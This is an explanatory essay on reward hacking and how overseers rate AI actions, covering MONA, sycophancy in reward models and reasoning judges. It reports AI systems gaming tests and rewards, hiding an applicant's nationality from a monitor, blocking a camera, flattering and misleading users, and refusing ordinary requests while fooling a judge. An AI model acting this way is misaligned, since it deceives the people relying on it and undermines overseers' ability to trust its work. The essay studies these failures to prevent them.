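A rater who sees the outcome of one choice still doesn't know how the alternatives would have turned out. Liang and colleagues give an example in which a customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both have them, but A costs $950 and B costs $770. A chatbot trained with hindsight feedback said that only A met the requirement, so the customer bought A, which has adjustable racks as promised. The utility of this purchase is 770/950, or 0.81, but the customer has no reason to complain because they never find out about B.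 Liang and colleagues also tried a fuller version of hindsight feedback that reveals everything about the options, which should prevent this problem. That is feasible for three dishwashers but not for most decisions, because nobody knows how the other options would have gone.

Chance causes another problem when raters only say which of two outcomes is better. Suppose cautious advice always brings a benefit of 1, while risky advice brings 2 with 90% probability and −20 otherwise, for an average of −0.2. A rater who compares one outcome of each will prefer the risky advice 90% of the time, and a reward model trained on these choices will learn to favour it. The shopping task avoids this problem because whether a television has 8K does not depend on chance.

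Users can also give a rating too early, when they have seen only the first and most pleasant part of an outcome. In one of Williams and colleagues' settings, simulated users asked a chatbot whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and then rated the chatbot higher, so it learned to leave out the risks. Raters who wait for the rest of the outcome may remember it inaccurately, as patients do with painful examinations. And the longer developers wait before scoring an action, the more room they leave for reward hacking that takes several steps.

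## Experiments with short-sighted training and far-sighted approval

An overseer can also score an action before seeing its results, so the agent gains nothing by arranging a good-looking outcome later. The overseer must then predict the outcome, as a customer does when rating a chatbot before the television arrives. Researchers have tried this with agents that act over several steps, where waiting for the outcome causes other problems.

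### Agents that act on approval

In 2014, the AI researcher Paul Christiano described an "approval-directed" agent. It estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action after long thought, and takes the one with the highest estimate. In chess, the agent plays the moves its overseer thinks are good, which may not be the moves that win. Christiano accepted this limitation because he expected mistakes to do less damage. If a bored overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent does careless work rather than pursuing a slightly wrong goal with all its ability.

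The overseer still has to choose the ratings well. In one of Christiano's examples, an agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes its overseer knows whether the bridge will collapse. If the overseer always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the rest, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so the agent crosses. If the overseer instead rates driving into a collapse at −1,000, the expected rating for crossing falls to about −9, and the agent takes the detour.

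Researchers who trained agents with rewards given by people were already asking how far ahead the agents should count those rewards. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) used a very short-sighted method called TAMER, and found that the five other projects they knew of were also short-sighted, though less so. Such methods were much easier to design, but the trainer had to micromanage the agent.

Longer horizons caused trouble partly because trainers give more praise than criticism. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, called the resulting loops "positive circuits". Suppose a trainer gives 1 for a step towards the goal and −0.5 for a step away. An agent with γ = 0 that is one step from the goal compares 1 with −0.5 and finishes the task. An agent with γ = 0.9 can get a return of about 2.1 by stepping back and forth forever, so it never finishes. The simulated bicycle went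 in circles for much the same reason.

In *Framing reinforcement learning from human reward*, Knox and Stone (2015) reduced the problem by letting the task continue after the agent reached the goal, so that finishing no longer ended the praise. Far-sighted agents then learned successfully from people. But praise caused problems again when the agent mostly updated its estimates for nearby states, a condition the researchers expected to matter in more complex tasks.

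Farquhar and colleagues cite research which found that people's feedback often already reflects an action's expected consequences. If a trainer praises an action because of where it will lead, an agent that also adds up the later praise counts the same consequences twice. This may be another reason to optimise human feedback short-sightedly.

### How MONA works

Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, turned approval into a training method in January 2025. They called it MONA, for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Three ways of training an agent differ in what they credit to an action a in state s:

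Ordinary training: r(s, a) + the expected discounted sum of later rewards

Myopic training: r(s, a)

MONA: rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval. The sum resembles a shaped reward, except that the overseer must not base the approval on seeing what the action led to.

MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which the high return requires at least two steps. An agent that blocks a camera so that it can later collect a reward twice is hacking in this way. MONA does not address single-step reward hacking, such as a flattering reply that earns a high rating directly.

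A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response that it could react to. Designers therefore have some control over which hacks count as multi-step. If they let an agent write, run and submit a whole program as one step, that step may contain a complete hack. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step small enough that the overseer can judge it accurately and that it can't do unacceptable harm on its own.

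They also prove a theorem about what each kind of agent has an incentive to control, meaning what it could control directly to get a higher score. In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, an incentive exists exactly when a path runs from the action, through the thing controlled, to something that counts towards the agent's score. Under ordinary training, an action affects the next state, which affects the state after that, and every later reward counts, so the agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward. Under MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval count, so the agent has an incentive to control only those two scores and the state its action directly produces.

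The proof depends on a diagram with no arrow from later states to the approval. If the overseer waits to see what happens, that arrow appears and the result no longer holds. Even without that arrow, the agent has an incentive to make the overseer think well of its action, whether or not the action deserves it.

An agent with no incentive to set up a later hack may still stumble into one. Farquhar and colleagues also give a small example in which an agent with a one-step horizon earns 91 and an agent with a two-step horizon earns −91. The one-step agent happens to choose a path that is also best in the long run. They therefore could not prove that a shorter horizon always reduces hacking or reward, though they expect that it usually reduces both.

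A MONA agent can do better than the expert who guides it. Suppose the expert always takes action A in the example of one now or three later, but would collect the 3 if they reached the state after B. With γ = 1, they value that state at 3. An agent that uses this value as approval compares 1 for A with 0 + 3 for B, and takes B. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent guided by an expert's values in this way always gets at least as much return as the expert. But the agent improves on the expert by only one step at a time. If the expert would also miss the 3 after B, the approval would be 0 and the agent would take A.

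### Writing tests and code

In the first experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A second model scored the tests for validity and correctness but, by design, not for whether they covered the problem. The reward for the program was the share of the tests it passed, with a small penalty for length. Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, on 649 problems and kept 500 for evaluation. They ran each method ten times with different random seeds.

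Ordinary training gives the tests credit for the program's later success. The numbers below leave out the length penalty, and all of them are invented except the weight of 0.1 that the researchers gave to test quality.

| Tests | Reward for tests | Reward for program | Credit to tests, ordinary training | Credit to tests, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten varied tests, of which the program passes seven | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
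| One easy test repeated ten times, which the program passes | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training behaved much as in the second row. When asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, with a list that was already sorted, and a program that returned the list unchanged. A correct program would also have passed, but calling Python's sorting function takes eight more characters, at a penalty of 0.002 each. Later in training, the model's programs returned a fixed answer.

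The MONA model earned a lower measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. It explored the same kind of cheating but did not learn it.

MONA did not reward varied tests either, as the table shows. The model presumably wrote them because of its earlier training, and MONA gave it no reason to stop. A model that began with poor habits might have kept them. The experiment also had an artificial start. The researchers told the model that it was a "bad programmer" and should write incorrect solutions, because it was otherwise too good at such problems for training to improve it. They think this instruction subtly affected what the model learned.

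### Loan decisions

In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. It was supposed to ignore the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any summary that discussed it. Farquhar and colleagues invented the applications so that the "correct" decision matched the applicant's nationality every time, but matched whether income exceeded expenses in only 70% of cases. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

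In five runs of each method, the MONA model scored close to this limit, while the model with ordinary training scored above it. Both models almost completely avoided the monitor's penalties. The model with ordinary training had learned to convey nationality in its summaries without mentioning it. To confirm this, the researchers changed only the stated nationality. The performance of the model with ordinary training dropped sharply, but the MONA model's did not.

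This is good evidence that rewarding the final decision can corrupt an earlier step that looks harmless, but weaker evidence that monitoring makes a model hide things. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so the model was rewarded for discussing nationality, yet it still conveyed nationality only indirectly. They think the model tended not to mention nationality even before this training.

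To test whether the hack needed two coordinated steps, the researchers gave the trained model's summaries to an untrained copy and compared the two models' decisions. Early in ordinary training, the trained model had little advantage over the copy, so it was mostly exploiting how any such model would react to its summaries. Its advantage grew later because it had learned both to write the summaries and to read them.

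### The blocked camera

In the third experiment, the researchers varied the horizon directly. An agent on a grid of 16 squares can push two boxes into a hole. It earns a reward of 1 for each box and loses 0.01 at every step. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The designer wants the agent to push in one box and stop, but the agent can instead block the camera with a box and then push both boxes into the hole.

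An episode lasts at most 50 steps, so the step penalties total at most 0.5. The cheating agent therefore gets at least 1.5 and the honest one gets less than 1, so a planner that looks far enough ahead will always cheat.

Farquhar and colleagues calculated how an agent should behave under a correct reward, which gives 1 for the first box and −1 for the second. They used the resulting values as approval. With a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in a single box, as intended. As they lengthened the horizon, it cheated from more starting positions.

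Adding random noise to the approval made the short-sighted agent fail at the task more often, and a longer horizon helped it succeed. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without cheating. So an overseer with poor foresight can compensate by letting the agent plan a little for itself, but has to know how much planning is safe. The safe horizon was longer in versions where blocking the camera took more boxes, but a designer who has not thought of the hack would not know how many steps it takes.

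Very noisy approval can also be worse than none. Agents with no approval needed a longer horizon to do the task, but they cheated less.

MONA might work only because a short-sighted agent never comes across the hack. To rule this out, the researchers started one set of agents with a policy that always cheated. MONA trained the cheating out of them in about as many steps as other agents took to learn the task from scratch. This supports the explanation that MONA works by changing the agents' incentives.

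In all of these runs, however, the approval came from someone who had already solved the problem. That is acceptable for testing whether the horizon matters, but it doesn't show whether a real overseer could give good enough approval.

### When approval depends on outcomes

An overseer who finds it hard to predict an action's effect may be tempted to try the action and see what happens. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task. They gave each summary to an untrained copy of the model, let the copy make the decision, and used the result as approval for the summary. Although the horizon was still one step and the agent could not coordinate with its future self, it learned to convey nationality because it could influence the copy.

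They list several ways of producing approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety.

| Source of the approval | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|
| The overseer forecasts how they would finish the task themselves | The agent learns only plans that the overseer could carry out |
| The overseer forecasts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | The agent may persuade the overseer that a bad action is useful |
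| The overseer relies on a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | Traders may foresee that a hack will pay and give it a high price |
| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator | The agent may nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | The agent gains from any hack that works in the simulator |
| The overseer waits for the real result | The agent has the same incentives as under ordinary training |

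The market belongs on this list even though traders only make forecasts, because they forecast the reward, and an accurate forecast repeats any error in it. In the loan task, a trader who noticed the hidden nationality would correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without understanding why.

Farquhar and colleagues expect the second row to be the best choice in many cases, because people can often judge a plan that they could not have produced or carried out. Their main experiments used this kind of approval. The team had not yet measured how safety changes from row to row in a realistic setting.

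### Approval that a program has learned

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) began testing this with the camera task. He trained two simple classifiers, one to predict how likely an action was to be part of the intended behaviour and the other how likely it was to be part of the hack. The approval was the difference between the two predictions.

| Training | Intended behaviour | Reward hacking |
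|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.7% | 91.5% |
| MONA with exact approval | 99.9% | 0% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 11.9% | 0% |

The figures for ordinary training and exact approval come from data that DeepMind released, so they confirm the original findings but do not repeat the experiment. Only the bottom row reports new training, and it provides little evidence about safety because an agent that rarely pushes a box into a hole has few chances to cheat. Heath trained his agents for 768 to 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each version once. He acknowledges that longer training might improve the agents or bring the hacking back.

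His set-up also loses one of MONA's advantages. Someone must label examples of the hack before a classifier can learn to recognise it, whereas Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA for cases where nobody knows what the hack looks like. A more informative test would train the overseer only on examples of good work and give the agent enough training to become competent.

### The dispute with hindsight feedback

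Liang and colleagues, who proposed showing raters a simulated outcome, give nearly the opposite advice from MONA's developers about when to rate an action. Each group can cite an experiment in which the other's kind of feedback failed. The table compares the two methods on a false answer from a chatbot and on the blocked camera.

| Behaviour | Approval before the outcome | Rating after the outcome |
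|---|---|---|
| A chatbot claims that a television has 8K when it does not | High if the customer believes it | Low once the customer finds out |
| An agent pushes a box in front of a camera | Low, unless the overseer sees some use in it | High if the reading looks good |

The chatbot gains by changing what the rater expects, and seeing the outcome corrects that expectation. But waiting for the outcome makes the rating worse for the box-pushing agent, because that agent gains by changing what the rater will observe.

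Farquhar and colleagues argue that for future systems with superhuman abilities, it will be safer to use foresight and deal with single-step hacks by other means, such as giving overseers tools to check an answer. They think a single-step hack is easier to detect than one spread over many steps. This is plausible for an overseer who has the relevant facts, but it does not hold for ordinary users. Liang and colleagues' shoppers gave almost the same immediate rating to a chatbot that misled them as to one that helped them. Someone with the product descriptions could have caught the false claims without waiting for a delivery.

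The better method therefore depends on what the agent can influence. A shopping chatbot can easily mislead a customer but cannot change a television's resolution, so hindsight suits it well. Hindsight is much less suitable for an agent with access to the sensors or records that will later measure its success. Many agents will be able both to mislead people and to tamper with these measurements, and neither method is enough for them.

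Developers could also keep outcomes out of training but check them when deciding whether to release a system. Training would then not directly reward the agent for making outcomes look good. This protection weakens if developers keep retraining until the outcomes look right, because they are then selecting by hand for agents that make outcomes look good.

### What short-sighted training gives up

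MONA's drawback is that it gives up surprising good plans. Farquhar and colleagues think a play like AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn this way, which in Go would be a pure loss. The tradeoff makes more sense when nobody can specify the reward properly and a bad surprise would be much worse than a missed opportunity.

For this reason, they did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They advised developers to watch more closely for reward hacking and fix it as it appeared. But they warned against using a weak monitor as part of the reward in ordinary training, which they compared to treating an infection with weak antibiotics. In their example, an agent trained to make money discovers it can send out malicious software, which a scanner catches. If developers then train the agent to avoid setting off the scanner, it may learn to disguise the software. An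 agent trained with MONA would have no reason to do this, because disguising code does not look useful to an overseer who doesn't know its purpose. They suggested considering MONA where even a low rate of disguised failures would be unacceptable.

### Ngo's objection

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that myopic training makes supervision much harder without a clear gain in safety. If an overseer's approval equals the true return each action will lead to, an agent seeking high approval benefits from working out what will happen later, just as a far-sighted agent does.

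Ngo also showed that any approval score can be turned into a reward for a far-sighted agent. If M(s, a) is the approval for action a in state s, the reward

R = M(s, a) − γ × (highest approval available in the next state)

makes the same actions best. In the example of one now or three later, with γ = 0.9, correct approval would be 1 for A, 2.7 for B and 3 for collecting the later reward. The formula gives 1 − 0 = 1 for A and 2.7 − 0.9 × 3 = 0 for B, which are the original rewards. Ngo concluded that the horizon makes no difference in itself, unless the agent can interfere with its own training.

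MONA's experiments do not refute this, because they never converted approval into a new reward. Agents with different horizons received the same imperfect rewards, and the short-sighted ones hacked them less. Defenders of myopic training can accept Ngo's formula and still object that designers usually start with either a rough reward or a rough sense of which actions are sensible. A small error in the reward can make a disastrous plan the highest-scoring one, while a small error in approval usually makes one action look somewhat better than it is. A person watching the racing boat would have disapproved when it turned back towards the lagoon, even if they had written the faulty score.

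Ngo replies that this works only while the overseer can judge actions without working out their consequences, which he says is impossible for difficult tasks. He imagines an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with pro-AI propaganda. To judge the opening paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book. If the prediction is detailed enough, the propaganda may influence the overseer before the agent has written it. Ngo thinks a prediction too vague to do this will also be too vague to guide complicated work such as building a rocket, where an early choice of bolt may matter months later.

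That seems too strict. An editor can tell that an outline is promising without imagining every sentence, and the camera agents managed with very noisy approval when they could also plan a few steps themselves. But pushing a box across 16 squares is much simpler than building a rocket, and none of these experiments shows how good the approval would have to be for a task that complex.

Ngo also considered letting the overseer watch a whole episode before approving each action in it. This would make the overseer's job easier, but he conceded that it would leave more room for manipulation. The loan model that learned to influence its untrained copy somewhat supports that worry.

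It is harder to test whether a model trained this way will still plan. In the closest test, training with MONA removed the cheating from agents that had always blocked the camera. Those agents had only a habit, which they showed at every opportunity. A language model that understood its training and had its own aims could behave well throughout training, and the overseer would approve of every step.

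## Tests of reward models that reason before they score

In the blocked-camera experiment, approval came from an overseer who had already solved the task. Chatbot developers have no such overseer, so they usually use a reward model trained on people's judgements. To make the reward model reflect before it scores an answer, developers can give it written principles, have it grade each step, or let it write out its reasoning.

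### From choices to scores

People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to give each a mark. To turn these choices into scores, developers usually use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If a reward model scores answers A and B at r_A and r_B, it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)).

Equal scores give a 50% probability that the person chooses A, and scores of 2 for A and 1 for B give 73%. If the person then chooses A, training moves the two scores slightly further apart. If the person chooses B, training pushes the scores towards each other almost three times as hard, because the model had given B a probability of only 27%.

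*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes the usual way to build such a scorer, which it calls a scalar reward model. The scorer is a language model whose last layer produces a single number instead of picking the next word.

The scores reflect the raters' mistakes. Suppose hurried raters choose a pleasing wrong answer over a correct one 60% of the time. The formula fits best when the wrong answer scores about 0.41 higher, and more ratings of the same kind only make that figure more precise. A chatbot trained on these scores may give the wrong answer far more than 60% of the time, since it scores higher every time.

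### How often agreement beat correction

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this kind of mistake in 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, then used the labels to predict people's choices. Agreement with the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors. But no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6%, and people also favoured truthful answers.

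The researchers then collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote or generated three replies to each: one that agreed convincingly, one that only corrected the misconception, and one that corrected it and explained why. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the agreement above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreement, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreement higher 45% of the time. People also tended to choose the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

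The 95% figure overstates the reward model's failure, because the bare corrections gave no reasons and the researchers had selected each agreement as the most convincing of 4,096 attempts. The human result is more worrying because the raters did not hold the misconceptions, so the agreements did not flatter them. They could not look anything up, and a well-written falsehood sometimes convinced them.

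The same reward model picked less sycophantic answers when Sharma and colleagues began each conversation with a request for truthfulness. By default, the model evidently did not use all of its ability to recognise the truth.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examines the question using three sets of human choices, including Anthropic's. On average, people preferred slightly more validating answers, but their preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. Ratings therefore don't encourage flattery in every case, and how much they do depends on the subject and on how developers collected them.

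### When more optimisation makes answers worse

A small bias in a reward model may do little harm until a chatbot trains on it for a long time. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the harm develops. Human ratings were too expensive, so they instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to compare 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these comparisons, and optimised a language model's answers against the smaller models' scores.

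The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the smaller model's score kept improving. One method of optimisation was best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The gain in the gold score then followed the formula

gain = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the language model would normally write. α is the initial rate of improvement, and β determines how quickly it wears off. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The table uses invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25.

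| Answers generated per question | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| About 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| About 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| About 24 million | 4 | 0 |

The researchers chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers per question, then found that it also held for up to 60,000. A similar formula, with log d in place of d inside the brackets, fitted the results for reinforcement learning.

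Larger reward models led to higher gold scores. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with size, so the improvement came from a smaller β. A smaller β delays the decline in gold scores, but under the formula they still eventually fall as long as β is above zero. More data also helped, but reward models of every size did little better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model had much the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

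Optimisation probably causes the decline by finding answers that the small model systematically overrates. Random errors in the reward model probably can't explain it. If the errors varied as much as the true quality and both followed a bell curve, half of any measured gain would be real and the gold score would never fall.

But the gold model is also a reward model, from the same family as the smaller ones. If they all overrate the same kind of answer, the mistake would look like an improvement in this experiment.

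### Principles written in advance

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic used a language model instead of people to judge which replies were less harmful. They showed the model two replies and a written principle, such as a request to pick the less harmful one, and asked it to choose. They then trained a reward model on these choices and on human choices about helpfulness. Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human ratings of harm, at a similar level of helpfulness.

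They also let the judging model reason step by step before it chose. The model became too confident, giving probabilities close to 0 or 100%, because it usually named a winner at the end of its reasoning. Training worked better when the researchers forced these probabilities to be between 40% and 60%.

Principles correct only the judgements they are applied to. The reward model for Claude 2 used AI judgements guided by principles for harmlessness but human judgements for helpfulness, so the principles did not correct people's preference for agreeable answers.

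A judge can also write its own principles for each question. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, tested this on difficult chat comparisons. GPT-4o chose the better answer 76.1% of the time without principles and 75.9% with its own. Its accuracy rose to 77.8% when the researchers kept only the principles that had led to the right choice. For a weaker model, Gemma-2-27B, the three figures were 59.1%, 64.0% and 68.0%. Selecting principles this way requires already knowing the right choice, so some of the improvement may come from that knowledge.

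### Marking each step

A reward model can also grade each step of a solution. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used school maths problems to compare this with grading only the final answer. Both methods led to about the same number of wrong answers. But step-by-step feedback helped remove faulty reasoning behind correct answers, and the best system cut the share of correct answers with such faults from a previous best of 14.0% to 3.4%.

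In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI also found a gain in accuracy, on harder problems. People labelled about 800,000 solution steps as right, wrong or neutral. The researchers then generated up to 1,860 solutions to each test problem and used a reward model to pick one. A model trained on the step labels picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for a model trained on final answers. The two models had different training data, but step-level training also did better in a smaller controlled comparison.

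Human labels on this scale are expensive. *Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning via Reward-Guided Dual-Phase Search* (2025) uses a cheaper method. A language model continues several times from each step, and the step counts as good if at least one continuation reaches the correct answer. These labels give the reward model some information about consequences, but the test is lenient. If a mistaken step still leads to the right answer 10% of the time, at least one of eight continuations will succeed in 57% of cases, and the step will be labeled good.

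### Reasoning before the verdict

Three groups published reward models in 2025 that write out their reasoning before they score. DeepSeek's model, from Liu, Wang and colleagues, writes principles for the question, criticises each answer against them, and scores each answer from 1 to 10. The model in *Reward Reasoning Model* compares two answers at length and names the better one. The model in *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) first classifies the question. For a chat question, it writes a list of weighted criteria. For a maths or coding question, it works out its own solution and compares the two answers with it.

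All three groups trained a judge by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for picking the answer known to be better and −1 otherwise. Each group also trained the same starting model, on the same or similar data, to judge without written reasoning.

| Model | Test | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 27 billion parameters | Average of four measures | 68.6% | 69.9% |
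| Reward Reasoning Model, 32 billion | RewardBench | 90.4% | 91.2% |
| RM-R1, 32 billion | Average of three benchmarks | 77.4% | 81.2% |

The overall gains are modest, but results differ widely between subjects. On RewardBench, a standard set of nearly 3,000 comparisons, reasoning raised the Reward Reasoning Model's accuracy on maths and coding from 90.9% to 98.3%, but accuracy on difficult chat questions fell from 85.1% to 81.1%. Similarly, giving reasons for their preferences helped people estimate coastlines but not judge advertisements.

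DeepSeek's results don't follow that pattern. On questions with checkable answers, its reasoning model scored 59.8%, while the scalar model scored 66.7%. The results probably differ because the Reward Reasoning Model started from a model already trained to solve such problems, whereas DeepSeek's started from a general one, and writing out an argument about a proof doesn't much help a model that can't follow the proof.

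The average score of DeepSeek's model rose from 69.9% to 71.0% when it judged each question 32 times and added up the marks. Using a second reward model to discard the weaker half of the judgements raised the average to 72.8%. The second model was scalar, so the best result depended on a quick score to select which long judgements to count.

By 2026, scalar models had caught up on some of these tests. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) reports that Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters, scored 93.7% on RewardBench, higher than the 32-billion-parameter versions of RM-R1 and the Reward Reasoning Model. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge notices small errors and ignores style, it scored 82.6%, close to RM-R1's best result of 83.9%. Better training data can therefore provide much of the benefit of written reasoning. Maths may be an exception. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026)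 finds that most of the best reward models for long answers are still scalar, but models that write out a judgement do better on mathematical reasoning.

Developers can also reserve reasoning for difficult cases. In *Reason Only When Needed* (2026), the judge makes five quick attempts and reasons at length only if they don't agree well enough. This saves computation, but the same trick can mislead all five attempts, and then the judge doesn't reason at length.

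### Judges that go by appearances

Chen and colleagues give an example of a judge misled by presentation. Someone asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. One chatbot lists eleven symptoms tidily, while the other gives seven with explanations and advises seeing a doctor. A judge trained without examples of good reasoning preferred the first reply, citing its clear organisation and wide range. RM-R1 gave accuracy the most weight, at 40%, and chose the second. Its written evaluation described some symptoms in the first list, such as painful red or yellow skin lesions and vision loss, as not typical of the disease.

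The second verdict sounds more careful, but part of its argument is doubtful. Sickle-cell disease can damage the retina, and doctors do list vision problems among its symptoms. RM-R1 had learned to check facts but lacked some of the knowledge needed to do so correctly. Because the reasoning is written out, a doctor could spot this mistake, which a bare score would have hidden, but a reader without medical knowledge might simply trust the judge more.

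### Training a model against a reasoning judge

A judge's accuracy on fixed pairs of answers doesn't show how a model will perform after training on that judge's choices for thousands of hours of computation. *Reward Reasoning Model* includes one test of this. A small language model scored 18.3 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, before training. It scored 55.4 after training on the reasoning judge's choices and 51.9 after training on GPT-4o's. The margins of error for the last two scores overlap, and the researchers did not repeat the training with a version of their judge that doesn't reason. Arena-Hard answers are also graded by a language model, so a model could score well by learning to produce what such judges rate highly.

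*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct comparison, with a design much like Gao, Schulman and Hilton's. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b served as the gold judge and scored answers from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores, some with written reasoning and some without. They then trained language models to score well with the smaller judges and checked the results with the gold judge. The table shows agreement with the gold judge on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

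| Smaller judge | Agreement with gold judge | Did training also lead to high gold marks? |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | No |
| 14 billion, no reasoning, with written criteria from the gold judge | 89.7 | No |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned by trial and error | 86.0 | No |
| 4 billion, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | Yes |
| 8 billion, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | Yes |

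Agreement with the gold judge on the fixed test did not predict how training would turn out. The 4-billion-parameter judge that had copied the gold judge's reasoning agreed with the gold judge least, yet models trained on its marks earned high marks from the gold judge. The judge with written criteria agreed most, but models trained on its marks learned to exploit it. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that reward models with equal test error are equally hard to exploit, but they compared only scalar models. That pattern seems not to hold when the judges work in different ways.

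The answers themselves cast doubt on this apparent success for reasoning. One of the models, based on Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to decline ordinary requests, such as one for an essay on good habits, and to surround the refusal with text that led the judge to rate it highly. The researchers found this strategy in all 100 answers they inspected. They had already included rules against such tricks in the judge's instructions, and adding more specific rules did not help.

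The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in the training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 preferred this model's answers to those of a standard competitor about 90% of the time, which put the small model slightly ahead of the far larger DeepSeek-R1. When asked for an essay, the model didn't write one, which a person would have noticed at once.

Copying the gold judge's reasoning probably gave the smaller judges its flaws as well as its standards, so answers that wrongly scored well with one also scored well with the other. In this experiment, reasoning made reward hacking harder to detect. When the smaller judges did not reason, a widening gap between their scores and the gold judge's revealed the hacking. When they did, both sets of scores rose together, and only reading the answers revealed the problem.

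The evidence comes from one gold judge and a few small models. The models based on Qwen scored lower on Arena-Hard than the one based on Llama, so some models may have more difficulty learning the strategy. Still, the experiment is a good reason to distrust a high score from one language model as a check on another, even when the two judges come from different companies.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) proposes screening judges before training for the flaws that a model is likely to exploit. If it works, this would be more useful than a general accuracy score, because a flaw that affects one comparison in a thousand can matter a great deal if a model learns to produce the kind of answer that triggers it every time.

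### Thinking longer and knowing more

A judge that reasons for longer usually still sees only the question and the answers. In maths this may be enough, since a capable judge can work out the solution from the question. But a judge of a shopping conversation can't work out whether a television has 8K resolution if nothing in the conversation shows whether it does. It can only assess whether the chatbot sounds reliable, and a dishonest chatbot will have learned to sound reliable.

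*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly argues that on commonsense and ethical questions, which have no answer key, a made-up but plausible reasoning step can be impossible to tell from a valid one by the text alone.

Repeated judgement has the same limit. If 33 independent judgements are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 88% of the time. But if the same fact is missing from all of them, they will tend to be wrong in the same way, and asking 33 times will mostly make the judge look more certain.

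Other scorers get information that the answer does not contain. They might run a program, continue a solution to its end, look up the product description, or see a simulated outcome, as Liang and colleagues' raters did. With this information, even a fairly simple scorer can catch a lie that a much more thoughtful scorer would miss without it, provided the chatbot can't tamper with the information.

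## Observation of systems in public use

Companies that run chatbots, feeds and search engines can watch what millions of people do with an answer or an advert. Most of what they record is immediate, such as a thumbs-up, a click or the length of a visit. They often compare two versions of a product in an A/B test, giving each version to a random group of users. But these tests may last only a few days, and they cover only what the company decided to measure.

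### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, which some 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI clearly saw the problem by Sunday and changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

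In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admits that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its second, longer explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

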